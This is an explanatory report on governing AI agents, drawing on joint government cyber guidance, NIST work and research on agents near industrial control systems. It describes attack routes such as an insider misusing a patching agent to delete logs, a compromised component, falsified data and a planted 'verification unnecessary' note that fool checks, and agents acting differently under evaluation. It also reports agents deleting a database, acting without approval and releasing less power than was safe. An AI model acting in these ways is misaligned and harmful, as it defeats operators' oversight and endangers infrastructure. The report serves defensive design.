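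Copies can also cause trouble when each one makes a sensible choice. If many customers' agents respond to a small price cut by moving to the same insurer, the surge in demand may lead it to raise its prices, and the agents may then all move to the next one, making the market unstable. A compulsory delay before each switch would slow the cycle, but only the operator of the marketplace could impose it on everyone.

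### Why human oversight saturates

Suppose a reviewer can properly check 60 decisions a day, and each of four agents refers 15 to her. If the insurer expands to 40 agents, she receives 600 a day and has a tenth of the time for each. The number of possible links between pairs of agents grows even faster, from six with four agents to 780 with 40.

Reid and colleagues describe how review deteriorates under this pressure. Reviewers develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic's paid testers showed, and they also start to trust the system's output and stop forming their own view of each case. Over time, they may lose the skills to judge the work. The decline can go unnoticed for a long time because a reviewer who approves everything looks efficient until something goes wrong.

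The framework therefore suggests a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. To find out whether reviewers still catch errors, the company can slip known bad decisions into the queue and count how many they approve. It can also reserve some claims for people to decide from scratch, which keeps their skills in use.

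Adding reviewers will not help if none of them can follow what happened, and the reasons for paying one claim may be spread across the records of the triage, assessment and payment agents. Software that searches and summarises these records can help, but when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it found that the AI systems it used to read records were often unreliable.

### How common connected agents are

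Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, except in coding tools. They based this on consultations in mid-2026 with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that supply agents. They had not yet found a company that deliberately linked agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When customer-facing systems did combine agents, one agent usually passed the whole original request to the next and then stopped. The accident date is therefore less likely to be lost in those systems than in one where agents summarise cases for each other.

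Reports of very large deployments don't necessarily contradict these findings, because the figures are for the number of agents, not the connections between them. Microsoft says it has hundreds of thousands of agents, and iTnews' *State of Data & AI 2026* reports a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 15,000 by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. A company could have 15,000 agents that each help one employee and never exchange a message.

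iTnews also cites a McKinsey report from November 2025 that fits the more modest picture. It found that 23% of organisations were scaling up agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any single function. Skills SA, a South Australian government agency, may be an exception to the finding on connected agents. According to iTnews' *Skills SA to treat multi-agent workflow as a reusable pattern*, it first used a multi-agent workflow to deal with training providers' compliance and intends to reuse the design.

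The consultations were small: the framework acknowledges ten people for information on industry practice. The researchers describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The consultations are reasonable evidence that connected agents were unusual among those companies, but they cannot establish how common such agents were across Australia or elsewhere.

### No measured effects and no required controls

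The framework lists possible controls and lets each company choose among them according to the likely harm, the cost and the use. It sets no minimum that every insurer must meet. It does not cover dealings between two consumers' agents, or cases where a person knowingly breaks the agreed rules, such as a repairer who deliberately misreads "authorised" to sell more parts.

The framework also does not measure how well the controls work. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective ways to stop errors from spreading, but give no figure for how many failures these handoffs prevent. Much of the evidence they cite on collusion and shared resources comes from simulations. An insurer deciding whether to pay for structured handoffs or more reviewers would have to run its own comparison, for example by putting the same faulty test claims through both and counting the wrong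 payments.

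## Agents in critical organisations: the advice of six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, three months before the Gradient Institute's framework, six government cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations where a failure could do serious harm. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, the services such as power and water that a country depends on.

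The guide is not binding. NSA (2026) classes it as an information sheet, and its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. The agencies sort the dangers into five classes: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected or malicious behaviour, failures that spread through connected components, and unclear accountability.

### An agent that deletes firewall logs

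In one of the guide's examples, an organisation uses an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access to the files on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. These logs record network connections, so deleting them could hide an intrusion. The insider is not in the IT group authorised to give such orders, but the agent's own permissions allow the deletion, and it installs the patches and deletes the logs.

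The agencies present this as a behaviour risk, but it is also a confused deputy problem. A prompt injection filter might not flag the insider's request, because it is ordinary and comes through the normal channel. The table applies five of the agencies' recommendations to the example.

| Layer | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the requester's role | Software refuses the insider's request | A malicious member of the IT group passes the check |
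| Narrower write access | The agent can change the files a patch needs but not the logs | Some patches need administrator rights, which may cover the logs too |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | The records survive the attempt to delete them | The agent stops the firewall from recording new connections |
| Rule against deleting logs | Software refuses the deletion, whoever asks for it | The agent shortens the retention period, and the firewall deletes the logs itself |
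| Human approval | The deletion waits for a person, while the patch can go ahead | The person approves it as routine housekeeping |

The role check depends on reliable information about who made the request. If the insider can pass it by typing "I'm from IT", the check is useless. A similar problem arises if the request comes through an orchestrator and the update agent receives only the orchestrator's identity. The software then has to pass the insider's identity along with the task, as in the delegation systems that Dantuluri and Sundi tested.

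Protecting the logs works even if nobody recognises the request as improper. It won't stop the agent from damaging other files, but investigators can still find out what happened. Human approval should also work better for log deletion than for ordinary shell commands, because organisations seldom need to delete firewall logs by hand and the reviewer would see few such requests. The agencies give no test results for any of these layers.

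### Access that grows with experience

The agencies recommend what they call graduated autonomy, which means giving an agent little access at first and extending that access as the organisation learns how the agent behaves. The update agent might begin by listing devices that lack a patch. It could then install patches on ten test laptops, with a person approving each one, and later install them on ordinary office computers without approval. If it made a serious mistake, the organisation would move it back a stage. People decide when the agent moves to the next stage, and the software must prevent it from taking on riskier work on its own initiative.

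The guide doesn't specify how much experience is enough. If the agent installed 300 patches without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as 1%, even if the installations were independent and typical of later work. At that rate, patching 10,000 devices would cause about 100 serious mistakes. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent would behave in different conditions, as Summer Yue discovered when she moved her OpenClaw agent from a test inbox to her real one.

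The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They recommend varying when tests take place and whether other agents are present, to see whether the behaviour changes. They also recommend continuing to evaluate agents after deployment, so testing should not end when an agent is promoted to the next stage.

### Authorisation at each action

In another of the guide's examples, an agent sorts customer support requests and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without reviewing what it needs. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent relies on the authorisation decisions made at start-up, the attacker can use it to manage customers' accounts, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

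The agencies want a central service to check the agent's identity and authority at every request. For privileged actions, the agent would also have to give fresh cryptographic proof of its identity and obtain a credential just before using it. If staff discovered the attack and withdrew the component's access, its next request would fail, whereas an approval stored at start-up might keep working for hours.

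Repeating the check doesn't help if the permissions are too broad. In the support example, the scheduling component had access it didn't need, so its requests would pass every new check against the same permissions. The organisation also has to limit the component to scheduling. The agencies also recommend separating agents from one another, which would make it harder for the attacker to reach billing and refunds.

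### Approval by several agents

The agencies recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve any action with high stakes. They advise organisations to rank actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but do not define the boundary between moderate and high stakes. Requests to delete logs always need a person's approval.

Suppose the insider instead asks the update agent to cut how long the firewall keeps its logs from 90 days to one, "to save disk space". The organisation might rate this as moderate because it can change the setting back, although it could not recover the lost logs. Three agents then review the request. If they are copies of one model and read the same explanation, all three may accept it, and their shared errors would make them little better than a single reviewer. The rule doesn't require the approving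 agents to use different models or different evidence.

The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. The harm it can do depends on the voting rule. The table is based on the assumptions that each honest agent wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests, that these errors are independent, and that a compromised agent approves every dangerous request.

| Voting rule | Dangerous requests approved, three honest agents | Dangerous requests approved, one of three compromised |
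|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 19% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 1% |

If one of the three agents is compromised, a majority vote is worse at stopping bad actions than a single honest agent, which would approve 10% of them. The attacker already has one vote and needs only one of the other two agents to make a mistake. Requiring all three to agree would make bad approvals much less likely, but it would also let the compromised agent block every legitimate action, including an urgent patch.

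Giving the agents different evidence would reduce shared errors. One could look up the requester's role, another could compare the change with the company's log-retention policy, and a third could check whether the work had been scheduled. None of them would need to read the insider's explanation. But ordinary software can do most of these checks for less money, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result. Agent approval is more useful for judgements that are hard to write as fixed rules.

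### Low-risk tasks and mission-critical work

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that the critical infrastructure and defence sectors increasingly use agents to support mission-critical capabilities. CISA (2026) repeated this observation when it announced the guide. Neither the guide nor the announcement names an organisation that does this or estimates how many do.

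The agencies favour caution partly because they consider security tools and standards for agents immature. Existing tests may give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies believe these weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until the methods improve, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed, since eliminating it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

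The advice and the observation are partly compatible, because a critical organisation has plenty of low-risk work. A power company could use an agent to summarise public reports without giving it access to anything sensitive. But the agencies also set rules for high-stakes actions, such as resetting systems and deleting critical records, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks should never attempt. These rules make more sense as protection for organisations that already go further than the agencies advise, or in case a low-risk task unexpectedly leads to a dangerous action.

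An organisation should rate an agent's risk by what the agent could do with its access, including things nobody intends, because the description of its task is a poor guide. The update agent's task, patching, is repetitive and well defined, two qualities the agencies associate with suitable work. But because the agent has broad write access to every device, a mistake or a malicious request could do widespread damage.

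Outside readers have interpreted the limit differently. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises the advice as using agents only where strictly necessary, which is stricter than the guide's wording. It also mentions PocketOS, a start-up whose production database an agent deleted in nine seconds. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes starting with lower-risk tasks and extending autonomy as security controls mature. The guide's conclusion supports the law firm's interpretation, since it tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, but it does not specify when they may move on to riskier ones.

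The UK's cyber centre gives a more practical test in its own summary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent is not ready for use if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. This test could rule out even a low-risk agent if nobody monitors it. The centre also says the organisation should settle who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it before deploying it.

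Operators of critical infrastructure do not seem to have published a direct reply to the guide. A September report by Australia's Actuaries Institute doesn't discuss the guide but takes a different approach to controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *Agentic AI*, the institute wants controls to match the risks of each use and the organisation's willingness to accept them. Under that approach, a company might use an agent for a sensitive task if the controls were strong enough. The agencies currently advise against such use.

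The agencies reserve human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences. The institute's further argument, that human review of every interaction would defeat the purpose of a high-volume agent, is therefore no objection to their guide. Its more relevant warning is that companies may choose the agent that passes security review most easily over the one that does the job best. A weaker agent may make more mistakes, and the institute points out that adding controls cannot make up for a lack of ability.

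### Australia's Information Security Manual

In September, the Australian Signals Directorate added controls for agents to its Information Security Manual, a much larger set of security recommendations. Australian government agencies and organisations that process government data must follow the Manual, according to iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills*. Other organisations must comply only if a law or official direction requires it.

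Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) covers several of the guide's recommendations but leaves out the graduated rules.

| Advice in the May guide | September 2026 changes to the Manual |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | New control |
| A register of agents | New control; lists each agent's owner, purpose, accounts, tools and data |
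| Least privilege | New controls on tools and permissions |
| Logs of agents' actions | New control; organisations keep the logs centrally |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Stronger wording in an existing control |
| Autonomy that grows with experience | No new control |
| Approval by several agents | No new control |
| Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | No new control |

Auditors can check whether an agent has its own identity or appears in a register. They would find it harder to judge whether an agent has enough experience to be given more autonomy, which may be one reason the Manual omits that advice.

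One of the new controls would directly help with the update agent. It limits each tool call to what both the user and the agent may do:

- permissions for a tool call = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions for the task

The insider has no right to delete firewall logs, so the software would block the deletion even if the agent had that right. The check wouldn't depend on whether "clean up" was an innocent request. If the insider did have the right to delete logs, the agent's narrower permission for patching could still block the deletion.

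The Directorate's *Using the Information security manual* (2026) calls the Manual "considered advice" that organisations apply through their own risk management. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* also notes that organisations must select and tailor the controls to their systems and tolerance for risk. A government agency that has to use the Manual might therefore still justify leaving out a particular control.

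It is also unclear how much the guide influenced the Manual. The September changes do not mention the guide, and according to IDM, the Manual already had controls on detailed permissions and role-based access in December 2025. The same Australian agency helped write both, so their similarities may come from its general approach to security.

Australia is also preparing a law that would require AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). In early October, the government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of the year. The law would address delays such as OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare intrusion, but it would not cover how a water company should restrict its own agents.

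### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to turn general security advice into specific controls for agents. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for all kinds of computer systems, and an overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

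Both agent overlays were still proposals in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). (US agencies must now call AI "super intelligence".) NIST had posted only one outline, for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. A finished multi-agent overlay could give auditors specific things to check, such as how agents approve one another's actions, but NIST describes the overlays as guidelines.

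NIST is also still asking whether an agent's identity should last or belong to a single task, and whether permissions should adapt in real time, according to the draft described in Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The six agencies already recommend a distinct identity for each agent and an authorisation check at every request. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes NIST's planned guidelines as voluntary, so its claim that the programme NIST launched in February turned the risks of agents into a compliance obligation is premature.

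*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which CISA, NIST and NSA released in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The deletion by the update agent would not count as a control incident, because a malicious insider asked for it.

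A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The co-founder also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the computer and the network but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga may gain from greater demand for security monitoring, but the criticism applies well to the update agent. That agent did what the insider asked, so investigators would learn more from records of who made the request and whose authority the agent used than from the model's reasoning.

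NIST may partly fill the gap by revising its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part of the revision would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Either part could apply to an agent that follows a malicious insider's orders.

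## Agents near industrial control systems: the joint government principles

The six agencies' May 2026 guide treats a power company's agents much like those of any other organisation. The equipment that generates power or moves water needs more specific rules. Nine agencies from seven countries had already published some on 3 December 2025, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The principles are voluntary and cover machine learning, language models and agents.

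### How a plant is controlled

A pump might fill a town's water tank while a sensor measures the water level. A small, rugged computer called a controller reads the sensor continually and adjusts the pump according to a fixed program. An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen and can change the setting the controller follows. If the screen fails, the controller keeps adjusting the pump.

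Hazardous processes often also have an independent safety system, with its own sensor and logic, whose only job is to put the process into a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On the tank, a float switch near the top could cut power to the pump whatever the controller was doing. The switch has to share as little as possible with the ordinary controls, because if both relied on one level sensor, a fault in that sensor would disable both.

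The December principles use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's systems into levels.

| Level | Equipment | AI uses the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect faults |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory control | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
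| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored plant data | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve office work or analyse plant data |

The agencies say language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. This describes usual practice and does not prohibit agents at lower levels.

### Why office security can stop a plant

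An office can restart a server overnight to install a security patch, but a pump or turbine may have to run continuously, so its patches wait for planned maintenance. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide that five US departments and agencies published on 29 April, describes how this and other constraints limit ordinary security measures.

Plant equipment can stay in use for decades, and older parts may no longer receive security fixes. A routine network scan can knock an older part offline. Most plant networks also lack authentication and encryption, so a controller may execute commands from any device that can format them correctly. Encryption can delay time-critical messages. Digital signatures are usually safer, because an expired certificate need not halt the process if the messages remain readable.

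Security software often cannot run on the controllers. The controllers may have too little computing power, their warranties may forbid changes, and many security products need a connection to the supplier's cloud service. The controllers' logs are also sparse. A plant that wants to check an agent's commands will therefore usually have to do so at a gateway in front of the controller.

### What the December principles advise

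The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, where safety means protecting people and property from physical harm. They say the models are too unreliable for this, in part because they tend to invent plausible but false information. An agent should therefore not replace a safety device such as a float switch.

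The advice is less clear about ordinary settings. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and they warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. But they don't ban such control, and changing an ordinary setting can become a safety decision as conditions change. For example, raising the pump's speed to use cheap electricity is a purely economic decision when the tank is half full, but it could cause a spill when the tank is nearly overflowing.

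The agencies prefer that a plant push copies of its data out to an AI system, ideally over a one-way link, rather than give the system a permanent path in. Someone who hijacks an agent through prompt injection then has no connection to the plant's equipment. The agent also can't request a fresh reading or change anything, so a person has to carry its advice back into the plant. The agent could still leak exported data such as network diagrams and engineering settings, which remain valuable to attackers for years.

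Responsibility for safety stays with people. CISA and its partners suggest sending an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, and logging the system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. They want staff to learn to check the AI system's output against other sources, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses. They also advise first asking whether an established technology would do the job.

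Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, then move to a more realistic system that isn't in production, possibly with real controllers attached. The AI system should go into the working plant for further tests only after that. The agencies set no pass mark. They note that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the certification requirements for safety equipment.

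If the AI fails, the process should return to conventional automation or manual control without interrupting critical operations. The plant's operators have to decide in advance what level of performance will trigger the switch, and their emergency procedures have to include a way to bypass the AI. Keeping the last setting is not always safe. If an agent raises the pump's speed and then crashes, the controller could keep overfilling the tank. It is better to restore a standard setting when the agent stops responding.

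### What the April 2026 guide adds

The April guide does not mention AI, but several of its measures would restrict an agent more precisely than the December principles do. One measure sets read and write permissions for individual values inside a controller, so an agent could read the tank level and change the pump's speed but not raise the level at which the alarm sounds. If an old controller can't enforce such permissions, the plant has to rely on a gateway or another control outside it.

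CISA and its partners also advise against connecting the plant's identity system directly to the office's. An agent identity from a service such as Microsoft's Entra should therefore not be enough to access anything in the plant. Access granted for a maintenance visit can expire afterwards. But the agencies insist on emergency accounts for urgent actions that normal access controls would delay. These accounts suit human operators, but an agent that held one could use it to bypass its own limits.

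Engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff should review changes to plant systems, with a full backup before and after each change. This review would be far too slow for every adjustment to a pump, so a plant could use it to decide which values an agent may change and by how much. The guide also recommends that each section of a plant be able to keep working without outside networks. The May guide's central check of every request would therefore have to let the pump keep running if the checking service fails.

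Shutting down the whole plant is sometimes the right response. If attackers reach the network that carries the safety system, the April guide suggests that an early shutdown can limit the damage to financial losses. If they reach only a disconnected engineering computer, the plant may reasonably keep running.

### Illustration: an agent proposes a new pump setting

The figures in this example are invented. A tank holds 1,000 cubic metres of water and contains 700. The town uses 200 cubic metres an hour, and the pump supplies the same amount. The level sensor then sticks at a reading of 400 cubic metres, and an agent that uses this reading proposes raising the pump to 350 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the tank would gain 150 cubic metres an hour and overflow after two hours.

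| | Read-only advice | Change an operator must approve | Direct action within fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Read exported data and write a recommendation | Submit a setting and wait | Set the pump anywhere from 150 to 250 |
| What a wrong proposal can do | Persuade the operator to enter 350 | Set the pump to 350 once the operator approves | Set the pump to 250, which fills the tank in six hours |
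| What stops it before the tank is full | The operator checks another sensor | The operator checks another sensor and refuses | Software refuses 350, which leaves more time to notice |
| Last protection | Float switch | Float switch | Float switch |

The operator's approval adds little protection if the screen shows the same false level that misled the agent. The approval request should show a reading from a second sensor. The approval should also cover only the exact setting on the screen, so that the agent cannot change it afterwards.

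Fixed limits slow the mistake without correcting it. At the lower limit of 150, the tank would lose 50 cubic metres an hour and run dry in 14 hours. A float switch at the top would not prevent this. With a time limit that returned the pump to 200 after an hour unless a person extended the change, the mistake would add only 50 cubic metres. The plant would also need a low-level alarm and a limit on how often the agent can change the speed.

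*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) proposes nearly the same progression for Jordan's water networks, from alerts to recommendations that need approval, and then to autonomous control with human oversight. The agent acts through defined functions, such as changing a pump's speed or closing a valve, which check the values it supplies and log each action. Decisions below a confidence threshold don't go ahead automatically. The threshold would not catch the stuck sensor, because an agent given a false reading can be confident in a wrong decision.

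### What agents may read and change

The May guide names no operator that uses agents, so it gives no example of what an agent is allowed to read or change in a working plant. Plants may also acquire AI in the devices they buy. According to the December principles, suppliers increasingly build it in, and some of these devices may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask exactly what the AI features do and to secure the right to switch them off.

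The permissions are clearer in research systems, which run on simulations or on copies of plant data. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for the control room of Greece's electricity transmission grid. The assistant works with a digital twin, a software model of the grid that uses real measurements. It may choose from a list of analysis tools and run simulations. Anything with an outside effect, such as sending a notification, needs an operator's approval, which is valid once and only for that exact action. Software outside the language model inserts every number the operator reads, so the language model can't invent one.

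Mylonas and colleagues tested four models on 118 tasks, three times each, for a total of 1,416 runs. The tasks included twelve kinds of hostile or faulty input. With the controls in place, the models never used an unlisted tool, exceeded their step limit, acted without a required approval or delivered a number the software hadn't supplied. When the researchers removed the controls, one model acted without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it.

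The second result is unsurprising, since nothing was left to require approval. The more useful finding is that, in a separate set of 590 runs, the main model obeyed every rule but still failed 6.3% of its tasks. It could also mislead an operator by reporting a correct number from the wrong analysis.

### Tests of physical checks

Several designs simulate a proposed change before it reaches the equipment. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) requires this check for every change to a production line's controls that a language model suggests. The check can block a dangerous command regardless of whether an attack, a misunderstanding or a faulty sensor caused it.

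*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a physical check on a small simulated power grid. A random generator stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials, such as overloading a line or cutting off part of the grid. A check of the commands' format let through all 421, a filter for suspicious wording let through 210, and the physical check let through none.

The zero shows that the software worked as designed, because the same grid model both defined which actions were unsafe and checked them. Rafy then gave the checker wrong information. When the lines could carry 20% less power than the checker assumed, it accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions. When the measured demand was off by up to 20%, it accepted 5.63%.

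*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five agents under attack in a simulated nuclear control room. The teams lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of attack sessions, depending on the model. Adding the same guardrails helped one model but made another easier to defeat.

### When the agent and the checker share false data

Rafy's errors were accidental. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examined what happens when an attacker falsifies the data that both the agent and its checker use. It simulated a local power network with 26 solar installations, whose output the operator had capped because too much solar power can push the voltage above its limit. Each request was to raise some of the caps. The checker predicted the new voltage from data that included the installations' own reports, which the attacker controlled.

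Xia's alternative takes readings from four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker doesn't control, and applies a simple rule at each one:

- measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ maximum permitted voltage

If the request passes, the system first makes a quarter or half of the change and compares the effect with the prediction. The table covers requests close to the voltage limit, where mistakes are most likely.

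| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same without the margin, plus independent meters and a trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

A bigger safety margin was a poor substitute for independent evidence. The checker also did worse when Xia fed the same four meter readings into the overall estimate of the network's state instead of using the direct rule, because the false reports outweighed the readings. When both methods were tuned to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct rule.

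The independent check was also vulnerable because it still calculated the predicted rise from the installations' reported output. An attacker who knew this got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia cut this to 20% by using the caps the operator had set instead. When the company's records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three electrical phases, the full check approved 12% of unsafe requests, because the company used the same records to interpret the meters.

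Xia then had three Claude models decide on the requests, with access to the meters but no enforced check. When given false data, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, because they usually chose to consult the meters. They caused three violations when the data included a note saying that verification was unnecessary. Wrong phase records led to five more. The enforced check would have stopped seven of these eight violations.

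The models also released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release. A simple script that treated the data as correct, backed by the enforced check, released 96%. An agent's caution may therefore reduce a utility's output more than the check does.

In a further test, two of the models could call the check as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, nearly all of which came from requests the check had wrongly passed. A compulsory check is most useful when an agent would otherwise skip it. A script that never called the check caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although the script then released no power.

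This single-author study covers one simulated network and one family of models, and the attackers in the tests with Claude did not adapt to the models' behaviour. Reading the meters on request takes minutes, so the method suits planned changes better than emergencies. Xia also mentions a testbed for agents in operational technology that the US Department of Energy released in July 2026. Shared tests would help because these studies use different systems and count different failures. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also calls for standard benchmarks of how well the models control equipment.

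### The case for more autonomy

A fault can set off more alarms than operators can read, and operators on some shifts are more experienced than those on others. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, cite both problems as reasons to give agents more of the work of fault recovery. A plant that struggles to staff its night shifts would have another reason to do so.

In a design by Vyas and colleagues, agents plan a recovery, simulate it and check it against the plant's limits before any equipment moves. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over. The team reports that small language models produced valid plans quickly enough in simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

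The time saved is mainly the minutes a person would spend reading alarms and choosing a response. According to *WaterAdmin* (2026), a study of community water supply, language models are too slow to do the controller's own work. The agents in that study set broader targets, such as forecasts of demand, while other software operates the pumps and valves in real time.

Rare events are harder to plan for, because a model's training data may contain few serious faults. The plant also changes over time. In Vyas and colleagues' design, the safety system takes over when the agents find no plan. It might not step in if the agents found a bad plan and the simulation accepted it. Rafy's checker made this kind of mistake when its line ratings were wrong.

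People also have to take over when the agent fails, which may be when the process is hardest to control. If an agent has run the pump for two years, the operator may have little recent practice at running it. CISA and its partners warn about this loss of skill and note that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which proposes a design for nuclear control rooms, argues that giving agents unrestricted authority would also erode the operator's authority to make the final decision. A plant could schedule regular shifts under manual control, though it would then save less labour than it hoped.

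An operator who has to decide quickly whether to overrule an agent needs to know why it acted. The agencies are unsure whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. An agent's written reasons may not help, because it can give a clear and sensible explanation for filling a tank that is already nearly full. In that case, the operator would learn more from a second sensor that measures the tank's level.
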